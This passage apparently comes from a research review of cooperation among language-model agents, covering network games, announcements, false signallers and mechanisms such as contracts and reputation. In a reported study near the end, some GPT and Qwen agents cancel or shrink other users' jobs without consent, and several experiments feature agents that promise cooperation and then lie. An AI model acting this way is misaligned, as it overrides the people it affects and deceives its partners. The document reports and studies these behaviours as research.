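Another test shows that the models do respond to what messages mean. Lorè and colleagues paired the partner's last action with a message about either mutual benefit or the partner's own score. Compared with the cooperative message, the self-interested one raised Gemma's expected switching by 11.9 points if the partner had just cooperated, but lowered it by 24.3 points if the partner had just defected. The other models also responded to the combination, though not all in the same way.

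Lorè and colleagues then searched the internal activity of Qwen and Falcon for a component that distinguishes cooperative messages from self-interested ones. Removing this component while the agents chose their actions in a prisoner's dilemma raised switching in Qwen from 6% to as much as 70%, depending on the layer. This suggests that the models use something related to the content of messages to keep their behaviour steady. But the researchers did not remove random components for comparison, so removing other components might also have disrupted the agents.

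All of these tests measure how consistently agents behave, and an agent that always defects is as consistent as one that always cooperates. The tests can't show how much of the rise in mutual cooperation from 42.2% to 72.3% came from agents believing their partners. Researchers could measure this by having agents play whole games with unrelated text in place of messages and counting how often they cooperate. They would also need to test larger models, which may not alternate in the first place.

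## Whether network structure helps language-model agents cooperate

In the experiments of Shi and colleagues and of Lorè and colleagues, agents talked and played in pairs or in groups where every agent interacted with every other. To test whether a network helps, researchers usually compare players who keep the same neighbours with players whose neighbours change every round. This comparison mixes the effect of network structure with that of repeated interaction, because players with fixed neighbours also meet the same partners again. Most of these experiments also leave out messages, so they show only how a network affects players who can't announce their intentions.

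### People on a ring

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static Network Structure Can Stabilize Human Cooperation*, had people play a donation game on a ring. Each person had two, four or six neighbours, half on each side, and chose one action for all of them. A cooperator gave up 10 points per neighbour, and each neighbour gained two, four or six times that amount. Cooperation stayed high when the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c was greater than the number of neighbours k. It decayed when b/c was k or less, and also when the experimenters shuffled the players.

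This matches the rule b/c > k from evolutionary theory, and Rand and colleagues present it as support for that theory. But people could produce the same threshold by responding to what their neighbours do, without copying anyone's strategy. Suppose each person's chance of cooperating equals the share of their neighbours who cooperated in the previous round. A person who cooperates then makes each of k neighbours 1/k more likely to cooperate in the next round. The person loses kc now and gains k × (1/k) × b = b in the next round, so cooperating is worthwhile if b/c > k. If the experimenters shuffle the players, strangers receive that benefit and cooperating is never worthwhile. The calculation ignores everything after the next round, but it shows that the threshold could result from either evolutionary clustering or reciprocity.

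The number of neighbours, k, matters in this calculation because a player can't punish one neighbour without punishing the rest. If players could choose a separate action for each neighbour, every link would be its own repeated game, and k would not affect the result.

Playing with a fixed partner can greatly increase cooperation even without a network. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, use data from an experiment by Montero-Porras and colleagues (2022) in which people played 100 rounds in pairs. People cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% of the time when partners changed. A difference of this size between fixed and shuffled neighbours on a ring could therefore come entirely from meeting the same people again.

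### The same ring with language models

In *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents* (2025), Han, Battu and colleagues repeated the ring experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI models that are now several generations old. They adapted their prompts from the instructions given to people and asked the model to pretend to be a human in a laboratory.

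In one set of runs, eight agents with two neighbours each played with b/c = 6 (r = 0.2). People in these conditions cooperate more on a fixed ring than with random partners. GPT-3.5 agents did not sustain cooperation on the ring and tended to switch actions every round, much like the small models that Lorè and colleagues tested without messages. GPT-4 agents cooperated more with random partners than with fixed neighbours.

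In a second set of experiments, with 25 agents and about 15 rounds, GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time regardless of the payoffs or the number of neighbours (k). GPT-4 cooperated often when agents had two neighbours, especially when the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) was above 2. It cooperated much less on denser rings when b/c was no greater than k. Han and colleagues write in the discussion section of their 2024 preprint that GPT-4 tends to cooperate whenever b/c is at least k.

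This seems to conflict with the paper's main conclusion that language models don't adjust to network structure, but it isn't good evidence of a network effect either. The prompts stated the costs and benefits, so GPT-4 may simply have cooperated more when the benefit of cooperating was large relative to its cost. Only the comparison with random partners tests whether fixed neighbours help, and it covers one combination of payoffs and neighbours, with five runs of eight agents.

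GPT-4 did respond to its neighbours' behaviour in a way that makes reciprocity possible. In another test, Han and colleagues gave an agent four scripted neighbours that all cooperated for five rounds, then replaced them with defectors in stages. GPT-4 cooperated often at first, but almost never after three of the four had been replaced. Han and colleagues report the same pattern for Anthropic's Claude in their results section but attribute it to GPT-4 and Mistral in their discussion, so the finding is clear only for GPT-4.

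One plausible explanation for GPT-4 cooperating less with fixed neighbours is that it cooperates by default and defects in response to defection. Agents with random partners had no memory of past encounters, so they had less reason to retaliate. On a ring where each agent chooses one action for all its neighbours, retaliating against a defector also harms a cooperating neighbour on the other side, which may then retaliate.

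Gao and Raffo's results are consistent with this. They tested five open models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters, in the game that the human pairs had played. Microsoft's Phi cooperated 28% of the time with a fixed opponent and 50% when told that its opponent would change. Meta's Llama also cooperated more with changing opponents, while Qwen cooperated in every round of both versions. Only Gemma cooperated noticeably less with changing opponents, as the humans had, dropping from 93% to 88%. However, both agents had a history of the game in the fixed version, whereas in the changing version the agent had no history of its opponent and the opponent had no memory. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of changing opponents from the effect of removing the history.

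### Lattices and uneven networks

A ring is an unusual network, and the groups were small. In *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) placed 625 people on a square lattice with four neighbours each, and 604 on a heterogeneous network with 2 to 16 neighbours each. On each link, two cooperators earned 7 points each, a player who defected against a cooperator earned 10, and every other outcome gave 0.

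Cooperation was almost identical on the two networks. It began at about 60%, fell quickly to about 40% and then drifted down to about 30%. According to many evolutionary models, the heterogeneous network should have produced much more cooperation, because successful hubs spread their strategy. The people in the experiment could see their neighbours' payoffs but responded only to their actions. People who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if many of their neighbours had cooperated too, while people who had just defected showed no such tendency.

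In a second phase, the experimenters gave the same people new neighbours every round, and cooperation was lower on both networks. Much of this difference may come from the order of the phases, because cooperation had already roughly halved over the 51 rounds with fixed neighbours, and the second phase started at about that low level.

Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, avoided this problem by analysing separate groups, 15 on a fixed lattice and 10 in which neighbours changed after each interaction. Across 400 people, they also found that a fixed structure did not promote cooperation.

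These results don't necessarily contradict those of Rand and colleagues. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues didn't use a donation game, so b/c has no single value. When a neighbour cooperates, a player gives up 3 points on that link by cooperating too. A neighbour's cooperation is worth 7 points to a cooperator and 10 to a defector, so the ratio is between about 2 and 3, which is below the lattice's k of 4. When a neighbour defects, a player loses nothing by cooperating, so the ratio becomes very large. The rule b/c > k therefore gives no clear prediction for this game.

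Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, repeated this experiment with language models on the same two networks. They first tried nine open models on the lattice, where average cooperation varied greatly between models and was highest for Qwen3 32B. They then chose a version of Meta's Llama 4 for the remaining runs because its cooperation was closest to the human level. This selection partly explains why the model resembles people in the next table, but it does not explain the effect of fixing the neighbours.

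| Network | Players | Cooperation with fixed neighbours | With neighbours rewired every round | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | People | 36.8% | 29.2% | +7.6 |
| Lattice | Llama 4 | 29.1% | 23.8% | +5.3 |
| Heterogeneous | People | 40.5% | 32.2% | +8.3 |
| Heterogeneous | Llama 4 | 31.4% | 36.1% | −4.7 |

Llama 4 cooperated slightly more on the lattice when its neighbours were fixed, and slightly less on the heterogeneous network. Averaged over the two networks, it cooperated about 30% of the time whether or not its neighbours were fixed. The prompts described only the previous round, so the order of the phases can't explain these differences as it might for people. But this also meant that agents couldn't respond to a neighbour's behaviour over several rounds, which limits how much fixed neighbours could affect cooperation.

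The agents also differed much less than people in how often they cooperated. On the fixed lattice, the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates was 17.0 percentage points among people and 6.9 among Llama 4 agents. It would have been about 6.4 if every agent had cooperated at random with the same 29% probability for 51 rounds. So the lattice had few, if any, agents that cooperated persistently, and a cluster of cooperators can't last without them. On the heterogeneous network, the agents' standard deviation was larger, at 14.8 points, perhaps because agents with 2 neighbours received very different prompts from agents with 16.

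Llama 4 responded to its neighbours, often more steeply than people did. On the lattice, an agent that had just defected reacted to cooperative neighbours in the opposite direction from people. Making one in five agents choose at random brought some results closer to the human ones but did not correct this.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues called the actions "green" and "brown" in their prompts so that the models would be less likely to recognise the prisoner's dilemma. But the payoffs make this a weak dilemma, because an agent surrounded by defectors loses nothing by cooperating, whereas in a donation game it would lose c for each neighbour.

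### The shape of the network

Other experimenters kept each agent's neighbours fixed and varied the shape of the network. In *NetworkGames*, Qiu (2025) gave 50 copies of a small Llama model different personality types from the Myers-Briggs questionnaire. Each agent played a prisoner's dilemma separately with each neighbour for 20 rounds. The cooperation rates in the table are the share of links on which both agents cooperated.

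| Network | Cooperation | Clustering coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Regular, four neighbours each | 47.8% | 0.09 |
| Small-world, few long-range links | 45.6% | 0.34 |
| Small-world, many long-range links | 36.7% | 0.14 |
| Scale-free, with hubs | 42.0% | 0.26 |

Qiu concludes that long-range links let defection spread, while tight local groups in the regular network protect cooperators. The clustering coefficients in the last column, from the paper's appendix, don't fit this explanation. The coefficient measures how often an agent's neighbours are also neighbours of each other, and it is lowest in the regular network. A ring in which each agent is linked to the nearest four would have a coefficient of 0.5. The "regular" network was therefore probably a random one in which every agent had four neighbours, and something other than local groups must explain its higher cooperation, possibly the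 equal numbers of neighbours.

Qiu also removed parts of the prompt to see which affected cooperation. Removing the history of play between the two agents hardly changed it, but removing the share of neighbours who had cooperated in the last round reduced cooperation from about 45% to 25%. These agents apparently responded more to how many of their neighbours cooperated than to what a particular partner had done. That is a poor basis for reciprocity, since a defector with cooperative neighbours would escape punishment.

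On the scale-free network, the most highly connected agents had a large effect on cooperation. Cooperation rose from 43.8% to 67.5% when Qiu gave the most connected 10% of agents a sociable, caring personality, and fell to 28.0% when their personality was domineering. Part of this effect is arithmetic, because a highly connected agent's own choices count on each of its many links.

In all of these experiments, each agent keeps the same model and instructions throughout, so strategies can't spread as they do in the evolutionary models. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, a 2026 conference paper, comes closer to those models because its agents' strategies replicate and mutate over 100 generations. Its 50 GPT-4o agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma on various networks, each following a strategy written as a prompt in English, French or Hindi.

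Cooperation persisted on every network, including the complete network, where everyone plays everyone. Agents therefore did not need restricted neighbourhoods to cooperate, perhaps because the game was repeated. Cooperation was highest on scale-free networks, but fluctuated widely on complete networks and on stars, where all links go through one central agent. More cooperative agents tended to earn higher payoffs on most networks, but not on complete networks or stars. This is roughly what network reciprocity predicts, because cooperators on a complete network cannot cluster. Cooperation also varied with the language of the prompts. Populations with Hindi prompts drifted towards defection, and those with French prompts were the most volatile.

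### Agents that choose their links

*Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011) found that cooperation stayed high if people could update their network links often. Participants cut links to defectors and formed new ones with cooperators, which gave everyone a reason to cooperate.

Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2025), in *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, let language-model agents change their neighbours. Eight agents, using small versions of Mistral, Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Phi-3, each started with $1.00 and played 16 rounds. A cooperator gave up 5 cents per neighbour, and each neighbour gained 10 cents. After each round, agents saw what a randomly selected agent had just done, and could then keep or drop it if it was a neighbour, or add it if it was a stranger.

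Groups made up of the two most cooperative models, Mistral and Llama 3, tended to gain links, while groups of Gemma agents lost them. This resembles the human pattern. But the study had no version with fixed links, so it is impossible to tell whether choosing links raised cooperation or cooperative models kept more links.

Fardnia and colleagues report that cooperation was highest when agents started on a random network, which they attribute to the network's random structure. The starting networks also differed in number of links, as the table shows for groups that mixed all four models.

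| Starting network | Average neighbours at the start | Price of cooperating in one round | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-world | 6.25 | 31 cents | 66% |
| Scale-free | 3.5 | 18 cents | 70% |
| Random | 2.5 | 13 cents | 76% |

An agent had to defect if it couldn't afford to cooperate. On the small-world network, where the average agent started with links to almost all of the other seven, an agent that got nothing back would run out of money after three rounds. On the random network, it could last eight rounds. The result may therefore be due to the random network having fewer links, rather than to their random arrangement.

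The wording of the prompt affected cooperation more than the network did. Agents cooperated 65% of the time with a neutral prompt, 89% when the prompt told them to maximise their own wealth and 93% when it told them to maximise society's wealth. Oddly, the instruction to be selfish raised cooperation by 24 points. Any stated goal may lead these small models to cooperate more, or they may cooperate to gain and keep partners.

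*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) reports a similar result in a search task where agents had no incentive to defect. One sentence in the prompt about how to begin changed the group's payoff by more than three times the largest difference between networks. A network effect of five or ten points is therefore hard to interpret unless it persists when the prompt changes.

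### A liar in the group

Links can also determine which messages an agent sees. El Mir and colleagues tested this in their stag hunt with one-word messages. Hunting stag earns 10 points only if all four agents do it, while hunting hare always earns 3.

One agent was first replaced with a program that always announced "stag" and then hunted hare. The group failed in every round, but one hare hunter is enough to spoil the hunt under the rules, so this result doesn't show how gullible the models are. The other agents' reactions are more informative. They chose stag 98% of the time in the first round, but only 43% in the second, after seeing what the program had done, and 38% by the fifth. With two such programs, the figure fell from 100% to 23% in one round.

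Mixtral and DeepSeek almost always reacted by switching to hare for the rest of the game, while Qwen and Llama usually kept hunting stag at least some of the time. The models that switched earned 2.42 points a round, and those that didn't earned 0.45. GPT-4o switched permanently in every relevant game with groups of four, but in fewer than half of those with groups of five and six, so these tendencies aren't fixed traits of a model.

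When the false signaller hunted hare only half the time, the group succeeded in 12% of rounds. It would have succeeded in about half if the others had always hunted stag, so most of the loss came from the others losing trust.

### When agents see only some of the messages

El Mir and colleagues then removed the liar and restricted which messages agents could see. On a ring, each agent saw messages from two of the other three. On a star, one central agent saw every message and the others saw only the central agent's. One version of the prompt explained the restriction and the other did not. The table shows the share of rounds in which all four hunted stag.

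| Messages an agent could see | Prompt explained what was visible | Prompt did not |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 70% | 100% |
| Two neighbours' (ring) | 5% | 100% |
| Only the central agent's, except for the central agent (star) | 0% | 80% |

Agents on a ring always succeeded when they didn't know about the restriction, but almost never when they did. El Mir and colleagues conclude that the missing messages themselves did little harm. They attribute the failures to agents worrying about what the hidden players intend.

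But the two versions also differed in other ways. The version without an explanation left out the number of players. The one with an explanation told agents to consider what unseen players might have said, and added "Is it safe to cooperate?", which itself gives agents a reason for doubt.

Leaving the number of players out of the prompt may raise success by about 23 percentage points even in runs where every message is visible. In those runs, groups succeeded in 77% of rounds when the prompt mentioned four players and said nothing about visibility, and in every round when the number was removed. Telling agents that they could see every message made little difference, with success at 70% compared with 77%, which is well within the margin of error.

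This can't explain the fall from 70% to 5%, because both of those prompts gave the number of players. That fall shows the combined effect of hiding messages and telling agents about it. The ring without an explanation suggests that hiding messages alone does no harm, but an agent there might think the players it can see are the whole group, and so not realize that it is missing any messages. An agent that knows there are four players could count the words it sees and notice that some are missing, so it is difficult to hide messages from it without revealing that they are hidden.

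The prompts without an explanation also hid the past actions of unseen players. That doesn't explain the perfect result on the ring, because all four agents hunted stag from the first round, so there were no defections to hide.

The agents had reason to be cautious, because the network restricted who heard whom but the payoff still depended on everyone. An agent on the ring that was certain its two neighbours would hunt stag would do better to join them if it thought the chance of the player it couldn't hear joining in was above 30%. But each neighbour also had a player it couldn't hear, so the agent had less reason to be certain of them. This problem would not have arisen if agents had played only with the neighbours they could hear, as on the lattice of Song and colleagues.

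El Mir and colleagues also put a false signaller on the star and argue that lies and restricted messages compound each other, but the evidence is mixed. The other agents hunted stag 13% of the time with the liar at the centre and 28% with it at the edge, compared with 24% on a star with no liar. A liar seems to do more damage at the centre, where every other agent hears it. When agents know they are on a star, cooperation is already low, so a liar at the edge can't reduce it much further.

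### Announcements, a network and a dilemma together

None of these network experiments with language models tests whether a network helps announcements overcome the temptation to defect. The table shows what each one includes. "Network" here means that agents play only with their neighbours.

| Study | Players | Announcements | Network | Temptation to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Simulated strategies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
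| Han and colleagues | Language models | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues | Language models | No | Yes | Only against cooperators |
| Qiu | Language models | No | Yes | Yes |
| *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* | Language models | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fardnia and colleagues | Language models | No | Yes, with changing links | Yes |
| El Mir and colleagues | Language models | Yes | For messages only | No |
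| Lorè and colleagues | Language models | Yes | No, pairs | Yes, in the prisoner's dilemma |

Lorè and Heydari came closest to testing whether a network makes announcements more effective. They studied messages in networks of 50 agents, but measured only how steady cooperation was. Alexander's simulations also combined signals, a network and a prisoner's dilemma, but used simple learning rules instead of language models.

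A direct test would use the same donation game in four versions, with fixed or reshuffled neighbours and with or without announcements. If the effect of announcements depends on fixed neighbours, they should raise cooperation more among agents that keep their neighbours than among agents that don't. A fifth version, with fixed pairs and announcements, would show whether a wider network adds anything beyond repeated meetings with the same partner. Hiding each neighbour's past actions would show how much the results depend on memory. Because unrelated text can make some models behave more consistently, the versions without announcements should include messages of similar length about something else. The number of players and the description of the network should also stay the same, since the stag hunt results changed so much when these varied.

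## Whether the evolutionary mechanism carries over to deployed agents

Song and colleagues offer their results as guidance for designers of robot swarms, peer-to-peer networks and autonomous vehicles. For announcements to protect cooperation among real agents as they do on the lattice, several things would have to be true:

1. Each agent deals mostly with the same few neighbours.
2. Strategies spread because agents or their owners copy successful neighbours.
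3. The population contains enough different strategies to form a cycle, and new ones keep appearing.
4. A defector that falsely announces cooperation bears a cost that a silent defector avoids.
5. Agents take in each other's announcements before they act.

The lattice mechanism also matters less if agents can recognise partners that lied to them earlier, because repeated play or reputation may then sustain cooperation without it.

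### What current systems make binding

A2A (Agent2Agent) is an open standard for communication between agents from different vendors. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Google launched it in April 2025 and the first stable version came out in March 2026. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* reports that more than 150 organisations had joined within about a year.

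An agent that uses A2A publishes an agent card describing what it can do, how to reach it and how to authenticate, so that other agents can find it and give it tasks. Under the A2A specification's principle of "opaque execution", agents don't need to share their plans. An agent can still write "I will use no more than half the credit" in a message, but nothing binds it to do so. The stable version of A2A added signed agent cards. A signature can help show whose card it is but can't guarantee how the agent will behave.

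Engineers of automated vehicles distinguish more carefully between announcements, agreements and orders. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025), known as J3216, covers vehicles that share their current state, share their intentions or seek agreement on a plan. It defines terms but doesn't prescribe a communications protocol. The table follows the 2021 wording, which the CCAM taxonomy, an EU-funded glossary, reproduces in its entries *Agreement-seeking cooperation* (2025) and *Prescriptive cooperation* (2025).

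| Class | Typical message | Example | What it binds anyone to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: status-sharing | What is happening now | A roadside device reports a pedestrian near a crossing | Nothing |
| B: intent-sharing | "What I plan to do" | A vehicle sends its planned path | Nothing |
| C: agreement-seeking | "Let's do this together" | Vehicles plan a merge | Nothing, since vehicles may depart from the agreed plan |
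| D: prescriptive | "I will do as directed" | A fleet's control centre directs its vehicles | The receiver follows the order |

In Class C, each vehicle must drive competently whatever the others do, so safety doesn't depend on anyone keeping an agreement. Only Class D messages bind the receiver, and they are orders based on an earlier understanding between the parties.

Sharing intentions can still be useful on the road. A crash is bad for both merging vehicles, so merging is closer to a stag hunt than to a donation game. Smoother merging would therefore be little evidence that announcements can sustain cooperation when agents gain by defecting.

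### A marketplace with agents from three developers

Suppose 1,000 small manufacturers each use an agent to buy parts through an online marketplace. Two agents considering new suppliers can each test a sample from one supplier and swap the results. A real test costs the firm that runs it $1 and saves the other firm $6. An agent can also make up a result at no cost, but it doesn't save the other firm anything. Before the swap, each agent can promise to run a real test. Mutual cooperation is worth $5 to each firm, so the dilemma strength is r = 1/5 = 0.2.

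The lattice model fits best if firms in the same district keep swapping tests with the same four others and adopt whichever agent works well for a neighbour. Suppose checking promises costs 50 cents of computation per exchange (γ = 0.1). If two neighbouring firms switch to an agent that runs tests only for partners that promise one, each makes $3.00 over its four exchanges. The silent defectors around them make nothing, so they have a reason to copy the pair.

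Real agents often have less stable neighbours. A2A lets an agent look for partners well beyond its district, and the vehicles near a car on a motorway change by the minute. Colleagues' agents that share a budget meet the same partners every day, but they usually form a single group in which each agent affects all the others.

The assumption about copying is further from reality. A developer can change every copy of its agent at once. If everyone in the marketplace silently defects and a developer with half the market switches its agents to conditional cooperation, then even if those agents meet partners at random, they immediately gain an average of 0.5 × $5 − $0.50 = $2.00 per exchange. Any developer with more than a tenth of the market could start conditional cooperation this way, without a network.

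An update can destroy cooperation just as quickly. On the lattice, defectors take over some patches of conditional cooperators while other patches survive. An update that turned all of one developer's conditional cooperators into false signallers would remove them from every patch on the same day.

Owners may choose an agent from a leaderboard instead of asking a neighbour. The table shows what would appear on such a leaderboard if firms met at random and each agent that responds to promises or lies about them used 50 cents of computation.

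| Developer | Firms | What its agents do | Average gain per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | Promise a test, and run it for partners that also promise | $1.70 |
| B | 300 | Promise a test, then make up the result | $2.50 |
| C | 200 | Promise nothing and run no test | $0.00 |

Owners would switch to B. Once everyone had switched, each firm would lose 50 cents per exchange and C would look better. Developer A could return only if more than a tenth of the market switched to it at about the same time. A well-mixed population goes through this same cycle and spends most of its time defecting.

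Large developers have an incentive that individual agents on the lattice lack. If developer A had its agents run honest tests for everybody, each customer would pay $1 per exchange and receive an extra $6 from the half of its partners that also use A. On average, A's customers would be $2 better off than if its agents ran no tests, provided other developers' agents didn't change their behaviour. By the same reasoning, any developer whose market share is above c/b, here one sixth, has an incentive to cooperate.

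This incentive has two weaknesses. An individual owner still saves $1 by telling its agent to make up results. And customers of rival developers would receive A's tests without running any themselves, so A could fall behind on a leaderboard even though its own customers were better off.

### The cost of lying in tokens

Song and colleagues interpret γ in engineered systems as computing time, energy or delay. They suggest that a small "computational tax" on complex reasoning might stabilise cooperation by making exploitation not worthwhile, and they call for further work to test this.

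At r = 0.2, unconditional cooperators in the four-strategy lattice model survive only if γ is between about 0.14 and 0.26. In the marketplace, that is 70 cents to $1.30 per exchange. If a million tokens of model output cost $10, 70 cents would buy 70,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel, while a false promise takes only one sentence. But if mutual cooperation were worth only 5 cents, a γ of 0.14 would correspond to about 700 tokens, which an agent might well use in deciding what to do. Computation is therefore a plausible source of γ only when the stakes are very small.

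Even then, the cost would have to apply to false signallers but not to silent defectors. A language-model agent that stays silent may read the same messages and reason for just as long as one that lies. An owner could also avoid most of the cost by giving the agent a simple rule, such as always promising to run a test and never doing so.

A tax on computation has the same problem, and honest agents that check their partners' promises would also pay it. A marketplace that could identify liars well enough to tax only them could fine them for lying instead. Fines might work very well, but the promises would no longer be cheap talk.

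The eight-strategy model allows fairly high cooperation at a much lower γ, but probably only if some agents stay silent and help only silent partners. Developers have no obvious reason to build such agents.

### Announcements that arrive but go unread

On the lattice, every agent knows its partner's announcement before acting. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) found that agents often lack this knowledge in more realistic tasks. They gave groups of users a shared resource and compared one agent serving everyone (a "coordinator") with teams in which each user had a separate agent. Only some teams could exchange messages. The study covered 77 scenarios in four settings and up to five models.

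Messages helped when researchers' agents shared a limited budget of computing tokens. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 7% of the best possible result without messages and 30% with them, while a coordinator achieved 64%. In a clinic where patients' agents competed for appointments, Opus 5 teams did better without messages, succeeding in 81% of cases, compared with 70% with messages. Even without messages, these agents could leave notes on shared patient records.

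The clearest evidence about unread messages comes from group orders and bookings. In each scenario, one user made a specific request, such as paying more than an even share so that others could pay less. In 94–99% of completed orders, the agent that placed the order had either received the request in a message or represented the user who made it. But the request was in that agent's context, the text the model works from, in only 47–67% of cases. Agents honoured the request 56–68% of the time when it was in their context and 19–36% when it wasn't.

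Failures this frequent would leave little room for the lattice mechanism to work. If conditional cooperators took in only 47–67% of announcements and treated the other partners as silent, a pair of them would earn 0.47 to 0.67 from each other, less γ. They would then spread through silent defectors only if γ was below about 0.12 to 0.17, compared with 0.25 when every announcement gets through. Unconditional cooperators at r = 0.2 need a γ of at least about 0.14 even without such failures. The calculation is rough, and its error rate comes from a different task.

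Paliskara and colleagues reran failed group orders with the platform blocking checkout until the agent had read all its messages. Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% when nothing changed. Sonnet 5 teams did so in 62%, compared with 30%. Letting only one lead agent check out made almost no difference.

Larger groups had a different problem in the shared-budget task, where the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four to sixteen agents. Telling agents what others intend won't help much if most of them do nothing.

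### How varied deployed agents are

The cycles on the lattice need at least three strategies. Three developers could supply them, but only if their models behave differently in the right ways. Copies of the same model often behave almost identically. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 18 of 30 agents gave a branch of their code the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time.

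Anthropic expects agents to vary more in real use, where they have different instructions, histories and developers. Johnson (2026) points out in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* that agents from different developers are entering phones, cars and drones, where they typically compete for shared resources such as charging slots.

Models differ in how they treat other users' work. In the shared-budget task of Paliskara and colleagues, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run and Opus 5 agents never did. But such differences alone don't produce a rock-paper-scissors cycle, because some source also has to reintroduce strategies that disappear. Owners who write their own instructions might provide this variety, though a developer's default settings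 probably won't.

### Identity and memory

Signed agent cards could help firms in the marketplace recognise each other's agents. A firm that received a made-up result could then refuse to test for that partner again. Firms with fixed neighbours could therefore rely on repeated play instead of the lattice mechanism.

The lattice mechanism would matter most if agents kept the same neighbours but couldn't use past experience, for example because each task started with an empty context and nobody kept a log. An owner could make that experience available by storing a short record of what each past partner did, which is probably easier than finding the right γ.

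But names are less reliable for agents than for people. Anthropic notes that an owner can copy or repurpose an agent at will, and that agents enter a market with no reputation to lose. A firm that has cheated could register a new agent, and a developer's update could change how an agent behaves under its old name. Records would therefore be more useful if the marketplace attached them to firms, which can't replace their identities as easily.

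### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

Designers can also change the game so that cooperation is in each agent's interest. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared four ways of doing this. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, for a total of six models. Each model played against every other and against itself, with instructions to maximise its own points. The experiment used four dilemmas:

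- In the **prisoner's dilemma**, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. A lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0.
- In the **traveller's dilemma**, two sellers each choose a price from $2 to $5. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller earns its own price plus $2 and the other earns that price minus $2. Each seller wants to undercut the other, which drives both down to $2.
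- In the **trust game**, one player decides whether to invest more money while the other decides whether to share the returns. Both get 10 points if they cooperate, but the second player gets 20 by keeping everything.
- In the **public goods game**, three players decide whether to contribute to a pot, which grows by half before they split it equally. Each gets back only half of what it puts in.

In the repetition condition, players kept the same partner, had an 80% chance of another round and could see the last three rounds. In the reputation condition, they changed partners every round but saw each new partner's recent actions. In a fuller version of this condition, they also saw what that partner's earlier partners had done.

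With mediation, agents proposed rules for a third party that would act on behalf of anyone who delegated to it, then voted on the proposals. A mediator might cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player that delegates alone. With contracts, agents proposed and voted on payments that depended on what each player did. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a contract could require a lone defector to pay its partner 2 points. Cooperation would then be the better choice whatever the partner did, because it would earn 2 points and defection would earn 1.

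The table shows average scores across the four dilemmas, where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Average score | Score after simulated selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's actions only | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

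Without a mechanism to support cooperation, every model except GPT-4o defected almost always, whether or not it reasoned before answering. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the dilemmas and about a fifth of the time in the public goods game. A market of agents like these would start with very few conditional cooperators for a cycle to build on.

The score fell by almost half when partners changed, even though agents could see their new partners' records. In theory, both kinds of record can sustain cooperation when another round is likely enough, but the models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record yet. More information about earlier partners lowered the score further. If deployed models are similar, publishing records may not be enough to make them reward good behaviour.

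The selection simulated by Tewolde and colleagues resembles how people choose AI agents more closely than copying between neighbours does. They started with equal shares of the six models and, over 1,000 steps, let users move towards models that earned higher payoffs against the current population. Users compared models across the whole population, with no network. Selection removed the more cooperative GPT-4o when there was no mechanism, but raised cooperation to nearly 100% under repetition, mediation and contracts.

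These near-perfect scores probably overstate how stable cooperation would be, because selection could only change the shares of the six existing models, and no developer could release a new one designed to exploit the others. In the evolutionary models, cooperation usually collapses because a new exploiter appears. Still, the result shows that selection can favour cooperation without local copying if the mechanism makes cooperation advantageous.

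In an appendix, Tewolde and colleagues list cheap talk among the mechanisms that can't resolve a social dilemma, because defection remains the best action after any announcement. They did not test cheap talk, and their argument doesn't show whether announcements would improve the mechanisms they did test.

### Reputation when agents choose their partners

In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026) obtained much higher cooperation with a reputation system called RepuNet. Groups of 20 GPT-4o mini agents wrote assessments of each other after every encounter, could pass them on as gossip, and decided which links to form or cut. The agents started with no links. Some had instructions to care about the group, while others were self-interested.

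One of the three scenarios tests announcements directly. A trustee proposes how to divide the proceeds of an investment. If the investor accepts, the money doubles, and the trustee can keep to the proposal or break it. The other scenarios are a prisoner's dilemma and a voluntary energy-saving programme. The table shows cooperation rates at the end of the runs.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
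|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

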